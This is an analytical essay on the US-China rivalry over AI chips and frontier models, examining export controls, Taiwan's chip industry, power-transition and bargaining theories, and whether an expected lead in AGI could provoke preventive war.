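This could change if AI becomes central to military power. A government that expected AI to decide the next war might fear a permanent shortage of computing power as much as Japan feared running out of oil.

China also has more ways around the controls. Japan could not hide the tankers it would have needed to smuggle oil, or develop a substitute for crude oil in eighteen months. Smugglers can carry very valuable chips in a few crates, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, at least until the new rule takes effect. China's domestic production is growing too. James writes that Chinese chips have cornered the home market, though this is weak evidence of their quality because both governments are keeping out foreign competitors.

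Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 is the clearest difference from 1941. Japan asked for oil until the last weeks of the negotiations, whereas China has turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell. China seems to want self-sufficiency, as the Japanese army did, but is pursuing it by building factories at home rather than by conquest. These choices suggest that Chinese leaders expect access to American chips to remain unreliable and think they can manage without them. In Copeland's theory, the first belief should raise the risk of war and the second should lower it.

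Nuclear weapons make the consequences of a miscalculation much worse. Japan hoped that the United States would tire of a war fought far from home and accept a settlement. China might hope for the same in a limited war near its coast, but each country could destroy the other's cities within an hour. In the bargaining model, no shift in power is large enough to make a war with losses on that scale worthwhile. Leaders could still start a war if they believed that neither side would use its nuclear weapons.

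The choice of 1941 also favours the pessimists, because that case ended in war. From 1949 until after the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union did not attack them. This is consistent with Copeland's theory, since the Soviet economy depended much less on Western trade than Japan's did, but it shows that denying technology to a rival does not always lead to war.

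### Taiwan's chip factories

Japan could solve its oil problem by seizing the Dutch East Indies. The nearest equivalent for China is Taiwan, a self-governing island that it claims as its territory. Taiwan produces about 60 percent of the world's chips and over 90 percent of the most advanced, according to the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the advanced ones, as well as the H200. These estimates are a few years old, and TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, so Taiwan's share may now be lower.

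Copeland thinks this concentration could lead to war if China expected to lose access to Taiwan's chips. He cites a prominent Chinese economist who said in June 2022 that China should invade Taiwan to secure the factories if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland published his warning that August and advised Washington to promise China a continued supply of Taiwanese chips, even if it withheld the machines for making them. Two months later the United States restricted both the chips and the machines. China had not invaded by November 2026. This counts slightly against the more alarming version of the argument, but the controls covered only some chips, and four years is a short time in which to test it.

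An invasion would also be a poor way to obtain chips. A captured oil well can produce again once engineers have repaired it, but a chip factory depends on foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and software, and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Copeland himself notes that an attack might destroy the plants and would bring sanctions on the rest of China's trade.

Others argue that the factories protect Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) reports that Chinese companies could make only about 6 percent of the chips China's electronics industry needed, and that TSMC supplied 70 percent of the shortfall. TSMC also made 92 percent of the most advanced chips designed by American companies, which gives the United States a strong reason to defend the island. After the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China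 held large military exercises but avoided restricting trade in Taiwanese chips.

Export controls may weaken the protection Taiwan gets from China's reliance on TSMC. If China cannot buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose from the destruction of the company's factories, and its potential loss shrinks further as its own chip industry grows. The United States would lose the main source of its AI chips. A Chinese government that had fallen behind in AI might therefore see some advantage in a war that damaged both countries' supply but hurt the United States more. This motive differs from Japan's in 1941, because China would be denying chips to the United States rather than capturing them for itself.

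Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, asks whether the United States and its partners should restrict equipment and design tools further, so that China keeps depending on imported chips. The threat of a cut-off would then help deter an attack, but only if China still receives something valuable and believes that the supply will continue if it keeps the peace. In 1941 the United States had already stopped the oil and asked Japan to give up its conquests in China as the condition for resuming sales, so it could no longer deter Japan by threatening to cut off that trade.

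## The United States and China in frontier AI today

The United States restricts chip sales to China to keep its lead in frontier AI. How that lead affects the risk of war depends on how large it is and which aspects of AI it covers. Chang (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power* that writing on this subject suffers from imprecise concepts and scarce data. Outside testers now publish usable estimates of the gap between the two countries' best public models. Estimates of how widely firms use AI are much worse, and outsiders know very little about how either country's military uses it.

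### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. This estimate covers only cyber tasks, such as breaking into a computer network.

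The American government's AI testing centre reported in September 2025 that the best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips and may have an interest in showing either that the controls work or that China is still dangerous enough to justify them.

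The two models in the British test have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies sell access to their best models but do not release the files. An open Chinese model may therefore trail a closed American one because Chinese developers are behind, because companies tend to give away models weaker than their best, or both. A comparison of countries should use each country's best model, whether open or closed.

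In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average, less than half the lag it later estimated for Chinese models. This is presumably partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the strongest open models in earlier years. Chinese companies now make the strongest ones, which makes it easier to confuse the lag of open models with the lag of Chinese models.

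An open model also gives its home country less of an advantage than a closed one. American firms and armed forces could download an open Chinese model the day it came out, so if such a model caught up with the frontier, the United States would lose its advantage without China gaining one.

All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

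A lag in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. A country six months behind then has models that handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If the length instead doubles every three months, the same lag leaves it with models that handle tasks a quarter as long. China could therefore be keeping pace when the gap is measured in months and falling further behind when it is measured in ability.

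### Computing capacity, adoption and military use

The United States' lead in computing power looks much larger than its lead in models. In May 2025 Epoch found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. Those clusters made up perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and secrecy may hide more of China's clusters.

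Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This is a politician's claim rather than a measurement. He also cited a lack of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, but Beijing has been limiting imports of the chip, so the lack of orders doesn't show Chinese companies' demand for computing power.

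If China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models, a lead in computing power does not produce an equal lead in models. Chinese developers may compensate by training their models more efficiently, renting chips abroad or learning from the output of American models. The American limits on overseas data centres would mainly affect chip rental. Computing power may matter more after training, because a country with five times as much can run roughly five times as many copies of the same model.

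Figures on adoption conflict the most. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age people in the United States used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16 percent in China. But an official Chinese survey counted 515 million users in mid-2025, more than a third of the whole population, which suggests that China may be level with the United States or ahead. Microsoft's estimates rely partly on data from its own products, which probably capture Chinese use less well.

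Firms' use of AI is even harder to compare. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 10 percent to about 17 percent. This change in wording moved the figure by more than most differences between countries that a researcher might hope to detect, so a useful comparison would need a Chinese survey that asked the same question.

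No index compares the two countries' military use of AI. American commanders said in February 2024 that AI software had helped them find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an opponent can. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) American forces have tried their systems in combat, while China has not fought a major war since 1979, which is some reason to think the United States is ahead. But strikes on militias are a poor test of how either country's systems would perform in a war between the two.

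### Four definitions of the same case

Whether the American lead counts as part of a power transition depends on which definition a researcher uses.

| Definition | What has to change | Is a lead in frontier AI enough? | Coding in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's file, read broadly | Primacy in a domain | Yes, if a rival is about to take it | China is the rising power, but is not clearly rising |
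| Organski and Kugler | Ranking by aggregate power | No | AI may delay, reverse or speed up an overtaking |
| Ding | Adoption across the economy | No | Too early to code |
| Powell | Odds of winning a war | Only if leaders expect it to change those odds quickly | Possible shift towards the United States, of unknown size |

Harvard's definition comes closest to treating the AI race as a power transition in its own right. If frontier AI is a domain, the United States is the ruling power in it. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is clear evidence that it wants to displace the leader.

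China's rise in frontier AI is harder to show. Harvard's team looks for a rapid shift in the balance of power, and China's lag behind the United States, which has moved between four and fourteen months without closing, is not obviously one. Depending on when researchers measured the gap, they could conclude that China was about to overtake the United States or that it was falling back. The outcome is also unknown, so this case cannot yet change the share of Harvard's cases that ended in war, which is twelve of sixteen.

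Organski and Kugler would not count a lead in a single technology. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint from August that has not been through peer review, argues that their theory nevertheless suits AI well. Other scholars tend to treat AI as a separate capability or as one sector of the economy. The theory instead traces power to demographic, economic and political capacity, and AI could act on each of them. In a simplified form,

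power = population × output per person × political capacity,

where political capacity is the government's ability to draw on the country's resources. The preprint develops this argument conceptually and does not estimate how large the effects would be, but rough numbers give an idea of what would have to happen.

The United States has roughly 170 million workers and China 730 million, but AI could in principle eliminate China's advantage. Suppose that each AI system could do one worker's job, and that the United States ran five for every one in China, matching the ratio of computing power in Epoch's figures. The two countries' workforces, counting both people and AI systems, would be equal once the United States ran 700 million systems and China 140 million. Today's systems cannot replace workers on that scale, and many jobs require physical work.

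AI could bring China closer to parity with the United States by raising its political capacity, meaning its government's ability to draw on the economy. At market exchange rates, China's output is 63 percent of America's. If AI made the Chinese government 27 percent better than the American one at drawing on its economy, China would reach the 80 percent threshold for parity with no extra growth (0.63 × 1.27 = 0.80). AI might do this by improving tax collection or industrial planning, though scholars have no measure of political capacity precise enough to detect the change.

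Ding's theory holds that the lead that matters is in adoption, where the evidence is weakest. It also suggests that a lead of a few months in developing models is small. If American industry took five years to put a new model's abilities to full use, a country that got an equivalent model seven months later could catch up by doing the same work in 53 months instead of 60. Modestly better training or management could make up for getting the model later.

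China's government seems to have noticed this possibility. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. This counts somewhat against Ding's view that China is preoccupied with being first. But China may miss the target, and officials may count devices that nobody uses.

Powell's condition requires a change in the odds of victory, so a steady lead does not meet it. The lead matters if leaders expect it to widen, or if the armed forces are about to use it for the first time. The British institute's result is more relevant here than a general index, because a better model may change military power fastest in cyber operations. But the institute measured what models can do in tests, and nobody has published a credible estimate of how much those capabilities would change the outcome of a war.

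### A ruling power that pulls ahead

In the usual account of the US-China case, the United States is losing ground and may be tempted to act before China becomes too strong. An American lead in AI could reverse this.

If China's dollar output grew two percentage points a year faster than America's, as assumed earlier, China would overtake the United States in about 23 years. If AI added one point a year to American growth alone, overtaking would take about 46 years. In that case, a lead in AI would give the United States a reason to wait, and Organski's theory would predict less danger for at least a generation.

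At purchasing-power parity, China's output is 34 percent larger than America's. AI might help the United States catch up, which would take about 29 years if its economy grew one percentage point a year faster than China's. A researcher who used this measure consistently would have to call China the leading state and the United States the one gaining on it, a description few people would accept.

China could meanwhile develop a motive for preventive war. Suppose that the United States has an even chance of winning a war over Taiwan now, and that Chinese leaders expect AI to raise that chance to 0.65 within a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left side of the inequality is (0.9 × 0.65) − 0.5 = 0.085. China would gain from war only if each side lost less than about 0.45 units by fighting, or 4.5 percent of everything at stake. Losses in a war between nuclear powers would probably be far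 larger. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that AI will have this large an effect within a single year, which the public measurements do not establish.

Both countries could also expect their positions to weaken over time. American leaders might worry about Chinese shipyards and factories while Chinese leaders worried about American AI, and each would then have an incentive to fight early. Neither would have that incentive if each expected its own strength to matter more. The danger depends on which of the two trends each government finds more alarming, and rankings of output or models do not show this.

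In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates talks on cooperation. China's belief is also a reason to worry less about preventive war, because a government that expects to catch up has less to fear from waiting.

### How AI could strengthen China more

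The American lead in models does not settle which country will gain more power from AI. Chang and Matthew Daniels criticise the idea of a broad race in which whoever uses the most AI soonest wins in *National Power After AI*, a 2021 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They argue that adoption also brings accidents and new vulnerabilities and, more importantly, that a major innovation changes the value of what countries already have. Railways, for example, helped countries rich in the raw materials for steel.

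The paper compares a widespread technology to a change in the environment that turns some handicaps into advantages and vice versa. On this view, the best way to forecast which country will gain from AI is to ask which one already has the things AI makes more valuable.

China already has much of what it would need to use AI in the physical world. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of all those installed worldwide, while American firms installed about 34,000. Most of these robots don't depend on frontier AI, but China has engineers who know how to install them and managers who know how to arrange work around them. If better models make robots much more useful, China may benefit sooner and on a larger scale than the United States. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centres need a great deal of it.

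China's population has been shrinking since 2022, which makes machines that replace workers more valuable there. This gives China more to gain from AI, whereas in the earlier calculation AI eliminated the advantage of its larger population. Both effects could occur, since AI might help China avoid a decline in output while helping the United States even more.

As an example, the paper suggests that algorithms that need a lot of data may favour authoritarian states, which already collect it on their own populations. This argument has weakened more than the others, because developers of large language models have relied mainly on text from the internet, books and computer code, and footage from street cameras adds little to that. Surveillance data may still help a government police its people, but that would affect its political capacity more than its models.

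China may also save money by following the United States. If Chinese developers can match an American model within seven months, they avoid some of the cost of finding out what works, and Chinese firms can use their models without paying American prices.

Suppose AI raised China's growth by one percentage point a year without changing America's. Measured at market exchange rates, China's output would then grow three points a year faster than America's instead of two, and would overtake it in about 16 years rather than 23. The case for China rests mostly on this kind of gradual gain. It is strongest if the benefits of AI come from factories and weakest if they come from running huge numbers of models, because China is short of the chips needed. Ding's finding that China ranked much lower on diffusion than on innovation also weakens the case, at least until better figures on adoption appear.

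The paper also expected China's total economy to exceed America's for the foreseeable future, which so far holds only at purchasing-power parity.

### What Xi and Trump say about the rivalry

Organski's theory also requires the challenger to be dissatisfied, and the preventive account requires one side to fear that its relative position will worsen. Public statements are weak evidence of either, since leaders choose them for their effect, but they show how both governments want others to see the rivalry.

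Xi Jinping has used Allison's phrase for more than a decade. In a 2014 interview quoted in Reporter.gr's *Η σημασία της υπέρβασης της «Παγίδας του Θουκυδίδη»* (2026), he called for cooperation to avoid the Thucydides Trap, which he described as destructive tension between an emerging power and established ones, or among established powers. The second half of that definition makes it broader than Allison's and allows China to count as an established power. After Xi's 2015 visit to the United States, Chinese state media wrote that he thought conflict between great powers came from suspicion and was not inevitable.

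In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi asked Trump whether their two countries could avoid the Thucydides trap. At the White House on 24 September, he said it "can be overcome", in the English wording of Raw Story's *Xi delivers ‘humiliating’ warning to Trump amid lavish White House welcome* (2026). He said the two countries should compete like runners trying to catch each other, not like wrestlers, where one wins and the other loses. The Irish Times' *China’s Xi tells Trump* (2026) describes his remarks as terms for avoiding military conflict.

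Digi24's *Întâlnirea Xi-Trump la Casa Albă* gives some of those terms. Xi wanted regular talks between the two armed forces and better ways of preventing crises. He also said that China's national rejuvenation could go hand in hand with making America great again. According to Beijing, he urged the United States in the private talks to oppose independence for Taiwan.

The change from a question in May to a statement in September could reflect growing Chinese confidence, but it could equally be ordinary diplomacy, because a guest on a state visit has reason to sound hopeful. The phrase would also suit Xi even if he and other Chinese leaders privately feared decline, since it casts China as the rising power and suggests that the United States would be to blame if it resisted.

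Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's government says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in building a fairer system of AI governance. "Fairer" implies that the present distribution of benefits is unfair, which is close to Organski's idea of dissatisfaction. But the United Nations is part of the existing order, and an AI order with settled rules hardly exists yet. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The usual test is whether the challenger accepts rules that the ruling power upholds, but it is difficult to apply when the challenger is asking for new rules and the ruling power is resisting them.

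American officials describe AI more openly as a contest for first place. Trump says he is proud that the United States leads the world in superintelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he agreed to a new alert system with China but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

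Some prominent Chinese experts also oppose slowing down. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published essays calling for more caution in developing AI. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, responded soon afterwards at a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered above everything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in aviation. Neither man speaks for the government, but their position makes sense for a country that is behind and expects to keep gaining. If China's elite had given up on catching up, it would presumably have welcomed a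 pause by the leading American companies.

The warmth between Trump and Xi matters, but Trump has only two years left in office. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Yet the Treasury and State departments, whose heads sat beside him at the meeting, had helped draft the new chip restrictions a few days earlier, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, attributes the restrictions to divisions within the administration. A president who cannot hold his own departments to a policy can hardly make promises on behalf of his successors, which is an example of the commitment problem. The trade truce between the two countries also runs only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness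 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The AI dialogue

During Xi's visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they describe the talks differently. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with "the next round" in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

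The two governments also seem to disagree about when their AI dialogue started. American officials described the November talks as the first. The Chinese wording implies an earlier round, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had already discussed AI during trade negotiations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, counts that exchange as the first dialogue and names Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng as its chairmen.

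The same report says that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. Three days before that, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Whether the two delegations met on the 27th remains unconfirmed.

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the summit includes this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping the technology under human control and did not mention military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which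 covered decisions to use nuclear weapons.

*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump said after talks with Xi Jinping that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. When an interviewer asked what those would be, Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions.

The dialogue could reduce the chance of an accidental war. Bessent expects the two sides to discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, and to compare ways of testing models before release. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Liao adds that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, so it is hard to know what such a channel should cover.

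The talks do much less about a feared shift in power. In Fearon's terms, they address private information but not the commitment problem. Neither government has offered to limit its most capable models or share the gains from them, and Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead.

Even exchanging information is risky. A government that reports an accident may reveal what its systems can do, and one that explains how it tests a model may show a rival where the model is weak. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the incident channel survived would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Both countries would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

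## Whether a prospective lead in AGI would provoke preventive war

Some writers expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that no rival could ever overcome. If the Chinese government expected the United States to gain such an advantage, it might go to war to prevent it. A channel for reporting AI accidents could help China if an American system failed, but it would not protect China from the advantage that a working system could give the United States.

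The argument that it would has five steps:

1. AGI is possible and could arrive soon.
2. The first state to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Its rival sees this coming in time to act.
4. An attack could stop it.
5. The rival thinks waiting would be worse than war.

If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17 percent. But leaders act on what they believe, so they could start a war to stop AGI even if nobody was about to build it, or if it would have brought no decisive advantage.

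### Whether the advantage would be decisive

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade.

A country could gain a decisive advantage through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. More than half of the experts saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. China has been seven months behind the United States on average since 2023. At ten times today's pace, a country that far behind would lack advances that now take almost six years.

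The best-known defence of the idea comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt and the founder of the data company Scale AI, Alexandr Wang (2025). They focus mainly on superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They compare a country that alone had it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, disagrees. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to advance in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country an advantage in everything. Even when AI makes discoveries, he thinks validating them and manufacturing the products will probably take years. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent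 or already exists. He still doesn't expect it to bring dominance automatically, because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives. He also considers a large-scale loss of control, which might leave the first state to build AGI weaker.

Mazarr's and Stokes's doubts resemble Ding's argument about diffusion. Their doubts are most convincing for weapons that a state has to build and test, and less convincing for cyber operations. A thousand small steps could happen quickly if AI did the research, so Mazarr's argument requires the steps to be slow as well as small.

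### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory underlies the inequality in the opening section, thinks AGI would leave nuclear deterrence, the most important constraint on great-power war, in place. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test a solution realistically in advance. The rival could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

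Suppose a state has 300 nuclear missiles in separate places, and AGI gives its rival a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and if the outcomes were independent, the chance that none survived would be only about 5 percent. The attacker would need about a 99.8 percent chance of destroying each missile to have even odds of destroying them all. But the outcomes might not be independent. A cyberattack on the command system could disable every missile at once, in which case having many missiles would offer little protection.

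Other analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defences impenetrable. Rendall and colleagues, who report both sides, doubt that anyone can settle whether deterrence would hold against a superintelligence. They compare people speculating about superintelligence to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, including certainty that deterrence would fail.

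If Fearon is right, even a much richer United States with far better conventional forces could not safely invade China. China would then have little reason to fight for its survival. It could still lose a limited, non-nuclear war over Taiwan, but it would have less at stake.

A state could still attack because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever its real capabilities. Miles Brundage also warns there that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. But China could protect its deterrent less dangerously by building more missiles and hiding them better, and it is already enlarging its arsenal quickly.

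### Disbelief and warning

Rendall and colleagues expect disbelief in superintelligence to reduce the risk of preventive war for now. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues do not regard this disbelief as good news overall, because it could also lead policymakers to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

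Skepticism about AGI may be stronger in China. CNAS reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as a guiding aim. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will follow American progress closely, because American AI projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. China might therefore have enough information to foresee a breakthrough but misjudge its significance.

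Disbelief that AI could give a decisive advantage already seems weaker in Washington. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". These slogans don't prove that Trump expects a decisive advantage, but if Chinese officials took them literally, they would have a reason to fear losing.

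Disbelief could also end suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be especially likely if a government could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. A government that had dismissed this possibility for years would be unprepared and have little time to negotiate.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when each government may misjudge what the other has. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The bargaining model partly supports Brundage, because a faster shift in power gives the losing side more reason to attack. Kreps could still be right if openness prevented enough misjudgments, but governments that race to be first are likely to become more secretive.

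### What war would have to cost

The opening section's inequality can show how much a feared lead in AGI would matter. Suppose China is the declining state, each country would have an even chance of winning a war today, and AGI would raise the American chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.9 within one period. With the discount factor still at 0.9, the left side is (0.9 × 0.9) − 0.5 = 0.31. If each country would lose c units by fighting, the right side is 0.19 × c. China would gain from war only if each country lost less than about 1.6 units, or 16 percent of everything at stake. Even if AGI made American victory certain, the limit would rise only to about 2.1 units.

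Now suppose that the fighting itself caused no losses but might lead to a nuclear exchange in which each side lost 10 units, as much as the whole stake. China would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 16 percent. Leaders have accepted risks of that size before. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war at between one in three and even. But Kennedy left room for a settlement by choosing a blockade over an air strike.

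Doubt about AGI lowers the limit sharply. If Chinese leaders thought the shift only 20 percent likely, they would expect an average American chance of victory of 0.58 in the next period (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5). The left side would be 0.022, and China would gain from war only if each side lost less than about 0.1 units. China would accept only about a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. If its leaders thought the shift less than about 14 percent likely, they would not want war even if fighting caused no losses.

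| Chinese leaders' estimate that the shift will happen | Most each side could lose if war is to pay China | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 units | 16% |
| 50% | 0.7 units | 7% |
| 20% | 0.1 units | 1% |
| Below 14% | None | None |

These limits depend on what the leaders think is at stake. A nuclear war would harm China many times more than losing Taiwan would, so in a dispute over Taiwan alone, Chinese leaders would accept much less risk than the table shows. If they thought the survival of their state was at stake, they might accept more. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war.

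### What an attack could achieve

The inequality also assumes that war would resolve the dispute permanently, but an attack on data centres would probably only delay AGI. In this example, the shift would reduce China's share of the stake from 0.5 to 0.1 in every later period. If each period is a year, a one-year delay would preserve 0.4 units for China next year, which is worth 0.36 units now. An attack that delayed AGI by a year would therefore benefit China only if its expected losses from the attack were below 0.36 units. If nuclear war were the only possible loss, its risk would have to be below about 4 percent for the attack to be worthwhile, even if China were certain that AGI was coming.

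Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

A single data centre is easier to damage. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. But a developer with several sites could move its work between them and keep copies of a trained model anywhere. An attacker would have to strike before training finished, and would need to know when that would be.

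Covert sabotage is more plausible than open war. Mueller notes that a missile strike would be obvious, while a government might never establish who was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. This makes such attacks harder to deter with threats of retaliation. Like the Israeli raids on reactors, a campaign of sabotage would probably fall below Harvard's threshold for war, so historical rates of war are of little use in estimating the likelihood of such a campaign.

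A crisis over Taiwan might be the most likely way for an AI race to lead to open war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would worsen tensions over the island. In that case, AI would be one of several causes of the war.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic study of the question. It develops a list of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in *Import AI 430* (2025). The table compares these variables with the bargaining model.

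| Variable | Closest equivalent in the bargaining model |
|---|---|
| Characteristics of the expected shift in power | The gap between p1 and p2, and how quickly it opens |
| Effectiveness of different preventive strategies | None, since the model assumes that war stops the shift |
| Costs of those strategies | The two sides' losses from fighting |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict with the rival | None, since the model assumes that the rising state will use its power |

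The last variable, which includes fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, helps explain why Britain did not attack the United States in the 1890s, although Britain's relative power was falling. British leaders did not think a stronger United States would threaten Britain's survival.

Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If the United States built AGI first, it would therefore be the more likely attacker, and it would attack because China was about to catch up.

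The size of the shift explains little of this difference. Suppose that the United States already has AGI and a 0.9 chance of victory, and that China will raise its own chance from 0.1 to 0.5 by building AGI too. The left side of the inequality is then (0.9 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.35. The United States would gain from war if each side lost less than about 1.8 units, which is only slightly above the 1.6-unit threshold for China when it was trying to prevent an American monopoly.

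Belief in AGI's power and the means to attack probably matter more. A state that already had AGI would have seen what it could do, so it would no longer hold back out of doubt. It might also be able to use AGI to carry out the attack and limit retaliation. A state trying to prevent an AGI monopoly, by contrast, would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology that nobody had yet built.

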